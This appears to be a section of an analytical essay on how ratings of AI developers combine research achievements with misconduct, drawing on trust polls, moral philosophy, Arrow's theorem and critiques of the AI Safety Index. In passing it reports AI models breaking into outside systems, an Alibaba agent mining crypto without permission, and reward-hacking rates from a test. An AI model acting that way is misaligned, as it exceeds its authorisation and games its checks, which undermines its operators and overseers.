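Unlike dossiers, polls ask the same question about several leaders at once. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab published a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, though 65 percent distrusted him. Distrust was 69 percent for Altman, 70 for Musk and 71 for Zuckerberg, and these differences are too small to rank the three in a sample of this size. Amodei did worse, at about 76 percent,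 according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*.

Three months earlier, pollsters had asked registered voters of all ages for their views of eight technology executives. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that Amodei scored well above Altman. The table gives net figures (positive share minus negative share) for both polls.

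| Leader | All voters, overall view, May 2026 | Ages 18 to 34, trust on AI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | −3 | −30 |
| Dario Amodei | −33 | −52 |
| Sam Altman | −51 | −38 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | −66 | −42 |

The two polls had different respondents and questions, and in the months between them Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. The August results also don't separate out people who had never heard of Amodei, since trust and distrust add up to 100 percent for each leader. Some of these people may have chosen "don't trust" because they had no reason to trust a stranger.

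These polls measure reputation, so a rater can't use them as evidence of what a leader has done. The respondents in August trusted Zuckerberg and Musk slightly more than Amodei, although Amodei's company had the best grade in the AI Safety Index the month before and theirs did much worse. The respondents weren't necessarily wrong, since the Index grades companies and they may have been thinking of something else, such as job losses. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) is even less suitable for comparing individual leaders, because it asked about the leaders of major AI companies as a group.

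Neither the dossiers nor the polls weigh a leader's achievements against misconduct. Some of the ratings described earlier do combine the two, but they grade companies rather than individual leaders. Anyone who wants to judge Altman or Amodei this way has no published method to follow.

### Whether good work can pay for a wrong

Even a rater who knew every fact about a leader would have to decide whether the good work made up for the wrongdoing. Some philosophers describe moral responsibility as a kind of bookkeeping. In *Responsibility* (1970), Jonathan Glover compared blaming people to keeping an informal balance sheet of their actions to judge their moral worth. Michael Zimmerman used the image of a ledger in *An Essay on Moral Responsibility* (1988). On this view, people are blameworthy if their conduct has left a bad mark in the ledger, even if nobody has discovered what they did.

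The ledger view lets a rater record good and bad marks without having them cancel out, just as a bank can record a customer's savings and debt without using one to pay off the other. To combine the marks into a single balance, the rater has to assume that good and bad acts can be measured in the same unit, and that it doesn't matter who benefited and who was harmed.

People who judge actions entirely by their results are the most likely to accept those assumptions. But even they compare what someone did with what that person could have done instead, so good results help to justify a wrong only if the leader could not have achieved them without it. Suppose a leader's product does 100 units of good and misleading the board does 10 units of harm, for a balance of 90. If the leader could have released the same product and told the board the truth, the balance would have been 100, so misleading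 the board made things worse and the product doesn't excuse it.

Others think that some wrongs cannot be offset. Thomas Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* (2019) examines the idea that good acts might cancel bad ones, roughly as carbon offsets cancel emissions. For example, a meat eater might donate to an animal charity. Carbon is an easy case because removing a ton for every ton emitted leaves the climate about where it would have been. Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in *Contra Askell On Moral Offsets* (2017) that people can offset acts that make the world a little worse, but can't make a murder acceptable by paying to save other lives.

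A common explanation is that a benefit to one person does not compensate another, an objection John Rawls made to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person may sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but when the gain goes to someone else, the person who loses gets nothing in return. If OpenAI's negligence did contribute to a teenager's suicide, the company owes his parents something it can't provide by publishing research on how models reason.

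A wrongdoer can make amends to the people affected. Linda Radzik argues in *Making Amends* (2009) that atonement aims at reconciliation with the victims and the community. By that standard, if Altman did mislead his board, the best response would be to admit it and be candid with later boards. In March 2024 OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These reforms address the old board's complaint more directly than any amount of safety research, although it was the new board that announced them.

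This view is hardest to hold when the stakes are very high. If a leader had made human extinction less likely, a lie to a few directors would seem trivial by comparison. Many philosophers who believe in firm moral rules accept that people may break one to prevent a catastrophe. But the heads of AI companies are poor judges of whether that exception applies to them. Marantz said that Altman, Amodei and Musk seem to see their competition as existential, so that anything is worth doing to win it. All three could use that argument to excuse the same kinds of misconduct. A rater should therefore ask for evidence that the world was safer because this leader broke this rule. It is hard to think of a case where anyone has produced such evidence.

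Credit and blame may answer different questions, in which case good work need not be weighed against wrongdoing. Gary Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. One concerns what an action reveals about a person's values, and the other concerns what people may demand of that person or impose as a penalty. T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) treats blame as a change in how we relate to someone because of the attitudes their conduct has shown. This account fits the OpenAI board well, since the directors could be grateful to Altman for building the company and still stop relying on what he told them.

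A board still has to decide whether to keep its chief executive, but that decision is mostly a forecast of how he is likely to behave and whether a replacement would do better. Past achievements and past wrongs are both evidence for that forecast, and the directors don't need to offset one against the other. An outstanding record of raising money, for example, is weak evidence of whether a chief executive will report a failed safety test.

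### How people weigh good and bad deeds

Psychologists have tested how people make these judgments. Dwight Riskey and Michael Birnbaum published an early experiment in 1974, *Compensatory Effects in Moral Judgment: Two Rights Don't Make Up for a Wrong*. They gave people lists of deeds that an imaginary person had done and asked how moral the person was overall. They varied the number of good deeds listed with a bad one to see how far the good deeds offset the bad one.

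Each additional good deed raised the ratings by less, and the ratings leveled off at a point that depended mainly on the worst deed. Adding or averaging with fixed weights can't explain this, because under either rule enough good deeds would make up for almost any bad one. The participants behaved more like a rater who caps the final grade after a serious failing.

Samuel Johnson and Jaye Ahn returned to the subject in *Principles of Moral Accounting* (2021). Over nine studies, they asked people to judge others who had done both harm and good. They wanted to know whether people were thinking mainly about results, about whether each act was right or wrong, or about the character of the person. They found four regularities:

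- Good acts partly offset bad ones.
- The size of the good act made little difference to how much it offset.
- A good act earned more praise if it came after the harm.
- A good act also earned more praise if it addressed a similar kind of harm.

Johnson and Ahn concluded that people were mostly judging character. A good deed that follows a harm and repairs something similar looks like remorse, while a large donation to an unrelated cause may only show that the donor is rich. Someone who cared only about results would give much more credit for a bigger good deed and would not care which deed came first. Johnson and Ahn also found some evidence that people considered results and moral rules, but less than character.

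Good deeds that come before the wrongdoing can have a different effect. In Daniel Effron and Benoît Monin's *Letting People Off the Hook* (2010), participants were more forgiving of a blatant offense if the offender had previously done good in some other field. A record of fighting teenage drug use helped to excuse sexual harassment, but a record of fighting sexual harassment did not, because it made the offender look like a hypocrite. When it was unclear whether the person had done anything wrong, good deeds in the same field did help, partly because they made the behavior itself seem more innocent. If the same holds for AI, a leader known for safety work would get little leniency for a blatant safety violation, and more for an unrelated offense such as mistreating staff. Someone who admires Anthropic's research may also read a vague report about Amodei more charitably than the evidence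 justifies.

None of these experiments shows how people ought to judge. The tendency to give most weight to the worst deed could be a bias, but for a forecaster it can be reasonable. Honest and dishonest leaders may both fund safety research, since it is good publicity, whereas honest leaders rarely deceive their boards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater starts out thinking a leader is equally likely to be honest or dishonest:

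| Evidence | Chance if honest | Chance if dishonest | Effect on the odds of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds a large safety program | 80% | 60% | Multiplied by 1.33 |
| Deceives the board | 5% | 40% | Divided by 8 |

The deception alone lowers the probability that the leader is honest from 50 percent to 11 percent, and adding the safety program raises it only to 14 percent. It would take eight such programs to bring it back above 50 percent if each were independent evidence. But a company that has funded one program for the publicity is likely to fund another, so more than eight would be needed.

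This argument supports giving extra weight to serious, well-established misconduct when predicting a leader's behavior. It doesn't justify reducing the credit for the leader's past achievements. A safety method that protects a million people deserves more credit than one that protects a thousand, even though participants in Johnson and Ahn's studies might have treated them much the same. Reviewers who grade companies by overall impression, as the AI Safety Index allows, may well make the same mistake.

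## What a fair combining rule would have to satisfy

Developers, the people their products have hurt, and the readers who act on a rating could together make at least six reasonable demands of a combining rule. Published ratings fail to meet some of these demands, and no rule can fully meet all six.

### Six reasonable demands

Better conduct should never lower a developer's score. Most rules meet this requirement, but a rater can violate it by accident, for example by scoring each incident's severity from 1 to 10 and averaging the scores. A developer with one incident at 10 and another at 2 averages 6. If it had prevented the smaller incident, it would average 10 and look worse. Adding the severities instead avoids the problem.

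A fair rule should not penalize a developer for being honest about its failures. Alibaba's researchers disclosed the crypto-mining by their agent themselves, and a rater who only counted known incidents would have marked the company down for it. The AI Safety Index's reviewers took a better approach, noting that the agent had acted without permission but also crediting Alibaba with having "properly addressed it", according to the Future of Life Institute.

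Raters should treat like cases alike, whatever the developer's size or country. The Index's grading scales set absolute standards for this reason, but its reviewers may not have applied them evenly to military work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all reversed earlier bans on military use. xAI has promised to deploy its systems for the military "without ideological constraints", and Mistral builds defense applications while disclaiming responsibility for how customers use them. Yet the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. They may have had a good reason, because Anthropic's model was the one reportedly linked to the Minab strike. If so, they objected more to the strike than to the contracts, and the rating should make that clear.

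Differences in national regulation make fair ratings harder. The Institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. A rater who discounts what Chinese law requires should also discount what OpenAI does because California's SB 53 requires it. If the rating is meant as a forecast, neither discount makes much sense, because a safeguard protects users whether or not the law requires it.

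The ranking should not depend on the choice of units. Google DeepMind has 40 papers on the Institute's list and a reward-hacking rate of 62.8 percent in Gray Swan's test, while OpenAI has 28 papers and a rate of 0.8 percent. Suppose a rater subtracts the rate from the number of papers. If the rates are written as percentages, OpenAI ranks first, 27.2 to −22.8. If they are written as fractions (0.628 and 0.008), Google DeepMind ranks first, 39.4 to 28.0. Any rule that adds or subtracts raw counts and raw rates has the same problem.

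No achievement should excuse grave wrongdoing, but under an equally weighted average it can. If every reviewer had given Anthropic an F for Current Harms in July, its overall score would have been about 2.2. It would have fallen behind OpenAI but still had a C and stayed ahead of the other seven developers.

Finally, a rule should separate developers whose records differ. The minimum doesn't, because it gives six of the nine developers a zero. Those six include Meta, which has a published safety framework and nine papers on the Institute's list, and Mistral, which has neither.

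### Where the demands conflict

A strict minimum rates each developer by its lowest score, so strengths can't compensate for a failing, but it also can't separate developers that share that failing. Averaging the scores would separate them, but it lets a high score make up for a low one. In an example from the handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's research center, a country scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures has the same average as one scoring 6 on all four. A geometric mean gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6, which limits compensation without ending it.

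A refinement of the minimum, which economists call leximin, gets closer to meeting both demands. It compares two developers' lowest grades and, if those are equal, their second-lowest, and so on. On the July letter grades, leximin ranks all nine developers without ties, in the same order as an equally weighted average of the letters. If Anthropic had an F for Current Harms, leximin would drop it to third, one place lower than the Index's own average would.

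Leximin has its own faults. It would rank a developer with one D- and five A's below one with six D's. It also treats an F for lacking a plan to control future systems the same as an F for uncontrolled harm today, so it does not single out grave wrongdoing.

A gate can single out grave misconduct, but then the rater has to define "grave". The philosopher James Griffin used the word "trumping" for cases where any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains. If a clean record trumped research, a leak of ten email addresses would outweigh a decade of useful papers. To avoid that, the rater has to set a threshold for seriousness, but two developers with almost identical incidents may then fall on opposite sides of it and get very different grades, which strains the demand to treat like cases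 alike.

Protecting honest disclosure conflicts with holding developers to account. A rater can't see a hidden incident, so a developer that successfully hides one gets the same score as one that had none. If disclosing an incident must never lower a developer's score more than hiding it would, the penalty for self-reported incidents has to be zero, and a company could avoid the penalty for any incident by reporting it.

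A more modest demand is that disclosure should be the better bet. Let *D* be the penalty for an incident that a developer reports, *H* the penalty for one that it hides and outsiders discover, and *q* the share of hidden incidents that outsiders discover. Reporting costs less on average if:

D < q × H

If outsiders discover one hidden incident in five, the penalty for a concealed incident has to be more than five times *D*, the penalty for a reported one. A rater can do this for minor incidents, but for a grave one, *D* may already put the developer near the bottom of the scale, leaving no room for a penalty five times as large. Raters are therefore less able to encourage disclosure of grave incidents than of minor ones.

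### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

Some conflicts remain however carefully a rater designs the rule. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a collective ranking while meeting a few mild conditions. The OECD handbook points out that building a rating is formally the same problem, with indicators in place of voters and the things being rated in place of candidates. Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied the theorem to industrial decisions in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (1986). For AI developers, the conditions would be:

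- The rule always produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings the separate criteria give.
- A developer that beats another on every criterion ranks above it overall.
- The order of two developers depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- No single criterion decides every comparison.

The circular ranking that pairwise comparison can produce shows the difficulty:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
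|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A | B | C |
| Incidents | B | C | A |
| Disclosure | C | A | B |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria, so deciding each pair by a majority of criteria gives no consistent ranking.

Any rule that favors no developer and no criterion has to declare a three-way tie here, because each developer is in exactly the same position as the others. A and B therefore tie even though A beats B on two of the three criteria. Since the order of two developers may depend only on how they compare with each other on each criterion, the rule must also declare a tie in every other case where one developer beats another on two criteria and loses on the third.

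Suppose instead that research and incidents both rank the developers A, B, C, while disclosure ranks them C, A, B. A and B are each ahead of C on two criteria and behind on one, so the rule ties both with C. A must then tie with B, even though A is ahead of B on all three criteria. This breaks the second condition, which almost nobody would want to give up.

Unequal weights don't solve this, because Arrow's proof covers them too. The only rules that meet the first three conditions let one criterion decide the order whenever it ranks two developers differently. A rater could meet those conditions by using the incident record as that criterion, but research would then count only when two developers' incident records were tied.

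The third condition may seem the easiest to drop. The Borda count, an old voting method, does so by giving points for each position in a ranking. A version for the July letter grades gives a developer one point for each rival it beats in a domain and half a point for each tie. Removing a different developer then changes the order of xAI and Z.ai:

| Developers in the rating | xAI's points | Z.ai's points |
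|---|---|---|
| All nine | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Without DeepSeek | 11.5 | 11 |
| Without Alibaba Cloud | 12.5 | 13 |

The Institute kept DeepSeek in the July edition as an exception. Under a Borda count, xAI would have lost its lead over Z.ai because of that decision, even though neither company had done anything different.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports an objection to applying the theorem to criteria, which the philosopher Susan Hurley raised about moral values. A moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so it makes little sense to require a rule that handles every conceivable ranking. The July letter grades offer some support for this, because deciding each pair by majority happens to produce no cycle among the nine developers. But a rater who wants to fix a rule before seeing the next edition's evidence can't count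 on there being no cycle again.

### Why the theorem does not condemn every rating

Arrow's theorem applies when each criterion supplies only a ranking. Grades and scores contain more information, because they also show how far apart the developers are. Here are the three developers from the circular case with scores from 0 to 4:

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 4 | 3 | 1 |
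| Incidents | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Disclosure | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Every criterion ranks the developers as before, but the average puts them in the clear order B, A, C. Removing C would not affect the order of A and B, and no criterion decides every comparison. The middle score also works and gives the same order. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki built a voting system on middle grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover voters who call candidates good or bad instead of ranking them.

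However, the scores have to mean the same thing across criteria. Suppose a stricter grader marks research as 4, 1 and 0 instead of 4, 3 and 1. Each criterion still ranks the developers in the same order, but B's average falls to 1.7 and A comes first. Balinski and Laraki therefore insist that graders share a "common language". The philosopher Michael Morreau showed that if graders' standards can differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again.

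The economist Amartya Sen proved that knowing how strongly each voter prefers one candidate to another doesn't avoid the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between voters. So a rater who scores research and harm numerically also has to know how a step up in research compares with a step down in harm.

Because the Index averages its domains equally, raising Existential Safety from an F to a C cancels a fall in Current Harms from a C to an F. On the Index's own definitions, better preparation for future systems then makes up for moving from occasional moderate failures to uncontrolled serious harms. Nobody asked the reviewers whether they accept that exchange, though perhaps some of them would.

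Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo, whose work the OECD handbook cites, showed that any set of weights implies that a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another, whether a rater adds the scores or multiplies them. In the handbook's example, an index of countries' technological achievement with equal weights implies that a country could give up 2 percent of its patents for a 2 percent rise in electricity consumption. Choosing a common scale lets a rater avoid the problem in Arrow's theorem, but it requires a moral judgment about what can be traded for what.

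### When research and harm lack a common measure

Some philosophers think that certain goods have no correct rate of exchange. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Ruth Chang (2013) describes two things as incommensurable when they "lack a common measure". Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Raz therefore argues that neither career is better and that they are not equal.

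The same test works on developers. Suppose one has excellent research and a poor incident record, and another is mediocre at both. A reader who can't say which is better might call them equal and give both a C. If they were equal, one more useful paper from the first developer would put it ahead. A reader who still can't choose after that paper didn't consider them equal, so giving both the same grade misrepresents the reader's view.

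Raz also argued that refusing some trades is part of valuing certain things. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thought that anyone who saw companionship as having a price would be unfit for it. If a product killed someone, the relatives might be just as indignant at a rating that offset the death against published papers. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. If so, a rater who writes for readers in many countries can't assume they will all refuse the same trades.

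Some hard comparisons have other explanations. John Broome and others think "better" is a vague word, as "bald" is, so it may be indeterminate which of two options is better. Other comparisons may look impossible only because the evidence is poor, as it often is for AI developers. Chang accepts Raz's argument that the usual three relations can fail, but proposes a fourth, being "on a par". In her example, Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative, and neither is more creative than the other. They can still be compared, because Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor.

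The practical response for a rater is to publish a partial ranking, which orders the developers that the evidence can separate and leaves the rest unranked. Sen has long defended such rankings. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argued that people can agree that one arrangement is less unjust than another without being able to rank every possible arrangement. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he treats Arrow's theorem as a reason to look for workable procedures under less restrictive assumptions.

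Sen's rule for choosing from a partial ranking is to pick any option that no other available option beats. With the July letter grades, a buyer could narrow the choice considerably by dominance alone, without using any weights. Suppose the buyer was choosing among Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Alibaba Cloud matches or beats the other three in every domain. But Z.ai has a slightly higher overall score, which shows that the letter grades leave out some differences, so a careful buyer would keep both Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai and drop the other two.

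Sen's rule can go wrong when choices are repeated. Suppose a buyer moves from a developer with better research to one with a cleaner record, which the rule allows because neither is worse than the other. A year later, the first developer has become slightly worse but may still be no worse than the second, so the rule would allow the buyer to move back. The buyer would then have a worse supplier than at the start. The buyer can prevent this by comparing each candidate with every supplier it has given up, as well as with the current one.

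A more basic objection is that people have to choose anyway. An engineer with two job offers accepts one, a hospital signs with one supplier, and a foundation with a single grant gives it to one applicant. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that there is often no good reason to compare the overall value of two goods, and gave the example of ranking every work of art. Chang replied that people sometimes do need to compare such goods. People choosing an AI developer often need to make this kind of comparison.

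People choosing between developers do have to weigh technical achievement against misconduct, but it doesn't follow that raters should do it for them. An engineer choosing an employer decides how much research matters relative to retaliation only for their own career, while a rater who publishes a single score decides it for everyone who reads the table. Having to choose between two options, such as careers in law and music, also doesn't prove that one is better.

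### A fair rule for each purpose

Chang and others hold that a comparison makes sense only with respect to a particular consideration. "Anthropic is better than Meta" is incomplete until the speaker says at what, or for what. A combining rule that is fair for one decision can therefore be unfair for another.

A licensing regulator needs to know whether a developer is safe enough to operate, not which developer is best. Gates suit this purpose, even if every developer passes or every developer fails. Published research should count only if it makes the licensed system safer. Treating like cases alike matters most here, because the state can close a business that fails. A regulator who depends on companies' incident reports also has the strongest reason to make honest reporting in companies' interest.

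A rating used for buying should let strong results offset weak ones more. A hospital that wants a chatbot for patients might require a minimum standard on self-harm and privacy, then average the tests that resemble its own use. That average is easy to defend because the tests all concern harm to the same patients. The hospital can choose its own weights and ignore developers that don't sell what it needs. A developer's misconduct elsewhere matters to the extent that it predicts how the company will treat the hospital and its patients. Meta's false statements about data privacy would probably count heavily, while a dispute over a rival's share price would count very little.

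An engineer choosing an employer may treat retaliation against whistleblowers as disqualifying, however good the company's research. The engineer doesn't have to justify that weighting to the companies, but a public rater does. A board hiring a chief executive is mainly predicting how each candidate will perform, but it also owes the candidates equal treatment.

An award recognizes past work, so the size of the achievement matters in its own right. The easiest way to be fair is to keep the award narrow. A prize for the best paper on detecting deception in AI models can go to researchers at any company without weighing the paper against the company's lawsuits. An award for the most responsible developer does require that comparison, and grave wrongdoing should rule a company out. The organizers can also act on weaker evidence than a regulator could, because a company denied an award over a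 false allegation loses some publicity, while a regulator acting on the same allegation could put it out of business.

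## Checking a rating before relying on it

A good rule for combining grades is no help if the grades are unreliable. Few readers have time to examine all the evidence behind a rating, but they can learn a lot about its reliability from what the rater publishes and withholds.

### Reviewer agreement

Suppose four reviewers grade a company's governance. If all four give it a C, the average is 2.0. If two give it an A and two give it an F, the average is also 2.0, although no reviewer thinks the company deserves a C. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the rater publishes the individual grades or their spread.

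The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades for the AI Safety Index confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. This may help reviewers be frank, since they can fail a company without having to deal with its reaction. But the Institute could protect its reviewers and still publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain.

With those figures, readers could see which close rankings to ignore. If three reviewers give a company a B, a C and a D, the average is 2.0 with a standard error of about 0.6, so another panel of equally good experts could easily have scored it half a point higher or lower. Readers would also benefit from knowing how many reviewers put one company above another, because a harsh reviewer lowers every company's grade, which widens the spread without changing the order. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba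 Cloud in July, and readers can't tell whether most reviewers preferred Z.ai or one reviewer strongly did.

SaferAI publishes more evidence for outsiders to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria and published the score, supporting quotations and reasoning for all 780 combinations. A reader who doubts a score can look up the passage behind it and make their own assessment.

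Another useful check is whether companies could contest their scores before publication. The Foundation Model Transparency Index allowed this in 2023, and its scorers settled their own disagreements before finalizing a score. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases open AI models, complained that the report did not disclose how much the scores had changed in talks with companies. EleutherAI also wanted the report to show disagreements between scorers as error bars.

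### Missing evidence

Raters often find nothing about a company on some subject and have to decide how to score it. When the Future of Life Institute found no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, some reviewers thought this left "not much to evaluate", while others cited the lack of reported incidents in the companies' favor.

A lack of reports from employees is better evidence of good treatment when they could safely have spoken up. The Institute notes in its grading sheet that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, so a lack of reports from DeepSeek or Z.ai is very weak evidence. It is slightly better evidence for Mistral, because EU law protects whistleblowers in France.

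The Institute was stricter about missing information when it assessed written whistleblowing policies. Its staff scored 29 items from 0 to 10 and gave a zero wherever they had no information. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel but has not published the policy, and it averaged 0.5. Google has not published a dedicated policy either, but described its arrangements in the Institute's survey and averaged 5.6, just behind Anthropic's 5.7. Some of the gap between Google and Mistral may therefore come from Google's willingness to answer questions.

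A reader can check how much a gap in the evidence matters by scoring the missing item first as an F and then as an A. If reviewers weighted the governance indicators equally, changing a company's whistleblowing record from an F to an A would add 0.17 to its overall score. DeepSeek would rise from 0.47 to 0.64 and Mistral from 0.33 to 0.50, and both would still fail. Z.ai would rise from 0.88 to 1.05, moving it from a D- to a D.

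Raters can also reduce the problem by asking companies directly. In 2024 the Foundation Model Transparency Index had companies submit their own reports, and several explained that they had used no human labor to create training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the main areas of new disclosure. Until then, outsiders could not have distinguished those companies from ones that were hiding how they treated their workers.

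### Funding and campaigns

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The Institute takes no money from governments or AI companies. Elon Musk provided seed money for a research grant program soon after the Institute was founded in 2014, but the Institute still gave his company xAI an F.

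Jaan Tallinn, one of the Institute's five directors and also a donor, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, so he has had a financial interest in the company the Institute rates highest. Readers should know about this connection, even though the Institute says the same conflict-of-interest policy applies to all its directors, and its directors don't set the grades.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, spent about $46 million in 2025, including $5.8 million on media and outreach. It also runs Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation launched in February 2026. It therefore has an interest in the public believing that companies are not regulating themselves well, and the Index's low grades support that belief.

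The main safeguard in this rating is the panel of outside reviewers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says they volunteered and that it selected them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Staff applied the same search methods and standards of evidence to every company, and the Institute publishes the grading sheets and survey answers. These measures limit the Institute's influence over the grades more than over the questions, because its staff still choose the indicators, gather the evidence and pick the panel. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's defense of its compliance with SB 53. Readers should know which reviewers also campaign, although few people who know enough to grade these companies have no opinions about them.

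A quick test of a rating's independence is to look for indicators that give companies credit for agreeing or cooperating with the rater. The Future of Life Institute has two, one for endorsing its call for a ban on superintelligence and one for answering its survey. It says it includes the first because an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. Z.ai's chief executive signed the call, and so did a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of those three companies' leaders did.

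That reason persuades only people who already think a ban is the right policy. A developer could consider the ban unworkable and still test its models carefully. Signing also takes little effort. The Institute said Z.ai's reliance on government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" as a strategy for controlling very advanced AI, and the company got an F for Existential Safety.

The survey indicator is easier to defend, because the public learns things from the answers that it would not otherwise know. But only Z.ai qualified for full credit on both indicators, and Alibaba Cloud received no credit on either. With equal weights, full marks on both would add 0.13 points to a company's overall score, far more than Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud. The two indicators matter much less at the top of the table, where Anthropic leads Information Sharing even though it has not endorsed the ban.

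Raters can also disclose conflicts as they arise. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the 2025 transparency index, took a job at Google that October. Wan and colleagues say the team had finalized the scores by then and that another researcher independently reviewed Klyman's work.

### Whether the method suits the company

After coming last in July, Mistral said the Index's framework did not suit how it develops models, NDTV reported. It also told Axios that there is a danger in letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on that power.

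The four developers that release the weights of their main models took four of the bottom five places. This could mean that the Index is biased against open release, or that these companies have done less about safety. To find out which, a reader can change only the grades on indicators that open release makes harder to satisfy. The clearest example is whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. With equal weighting, raising Mistral from an F to an A on that indicator would add 0.07 to its score and leave it in last place.

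Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised when it signed international commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Mistral's point about concentrated power is stronger. The Future of Life Institute lists concentration of power among the harms that its Current Harms domain fails to capture, and says it intends to cover more of these harms.

In 2023 EleutherAI made a similar but more detailed objection to the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, arguing that it really measured how well companies documented their commercial products. Its main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from a research collaboration. The model lost points because its creators did not report how many people it affected or which industries used it, but they could not know this because anyone could download it. EleutherAI counted more than ten questions that did not apply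 to such a model, while releasing weights and training data earned only three points out of 100. EleutherAI calculated that BLOOM-Z deserved 85, when the highest score in the index was 54. Some of the critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z.

The index's researchers replied that releasing weights earned points on six indicators. EleutherAI answered that OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 had also earned points on five of those six. It also admitted that an earlier version of its critique had overlooked the sixth, and that open models had scored better than closed ones overall.

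Later editions addressed part of the complaint. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators for 2025 after outside review, and they describe the index as a measure of companies, as EleutherAI said it had always been. All 13 developers they scored are businesses. Open developers still scored higher on average, but three of them, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30, compared with about 40 for all developers.

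### What the number means

Stein-Perlman was uneasy about the percentage scores on AI Lab Watch but thought they were better than nothing, because a more cautious format would lose real information. Someone who had worked on the site's design said the scores helped visitors find the topics where companies differed most without reading a huge amount of text. One reader liked the site's breakdown of each company's position but thought it was silly to give scores based on guesswork, and asked what 100, 50 or 37 percent would mean.

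Readers can ask what any rating measures. A score of 37 percent usually means that a company earned 37 percent of the points on somebody's list, so its meaning depends on what is on that list. It doesn't mean that the company is 37 percent safe or has a 37 percent chance of avoiding disaster.

Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues rated, with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. To make these percentages easier to interpret, the researchers also report that a company matching the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent. Anthropic had therefore reached a little under two-thirds of what the industry had already shown to be possible. The remaining 46 points are for practices that no AI company had fully adopted, which the researchers took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

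Rankings are even easier to misread, because they show only how companies compare with one another. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, to contrast its rank with the Minab allegations. Those experts had ranked it first of nine companies with a grade of C+, and one of them described its plan for reducing the risks of very advanced AI as "sensible but entirely inadequate".

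### Effects on companies

The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, citing the fact that more than half of the companies now answer it, when at first there was little interest. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called the five responses to the December 2025 survey a win for transparency. But participation has stopped growing. Five of eight companies answered that survey (Fortune, 2025), and five of nine answered in 2026.

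Changes to whistleblowing policies are harder to attribute to a rating. Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two developers with published policies, updated them in early 2026, after the Index had begun grading such policies. But California's SB 53 took effect that January and requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report certain dangers. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting any "specific and substantial danger" to the public from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses the same phrase, which suggests that Meta was responding to the law.

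The best evidence that a rating can affect what companies disclose comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In 2024, companies were asked to write reports for the index, and in them they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. Because they wrote the reports for the index, it is hard to attribute the new information to anything else. According to Wan and colleagues, these disclosures accounted for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58.

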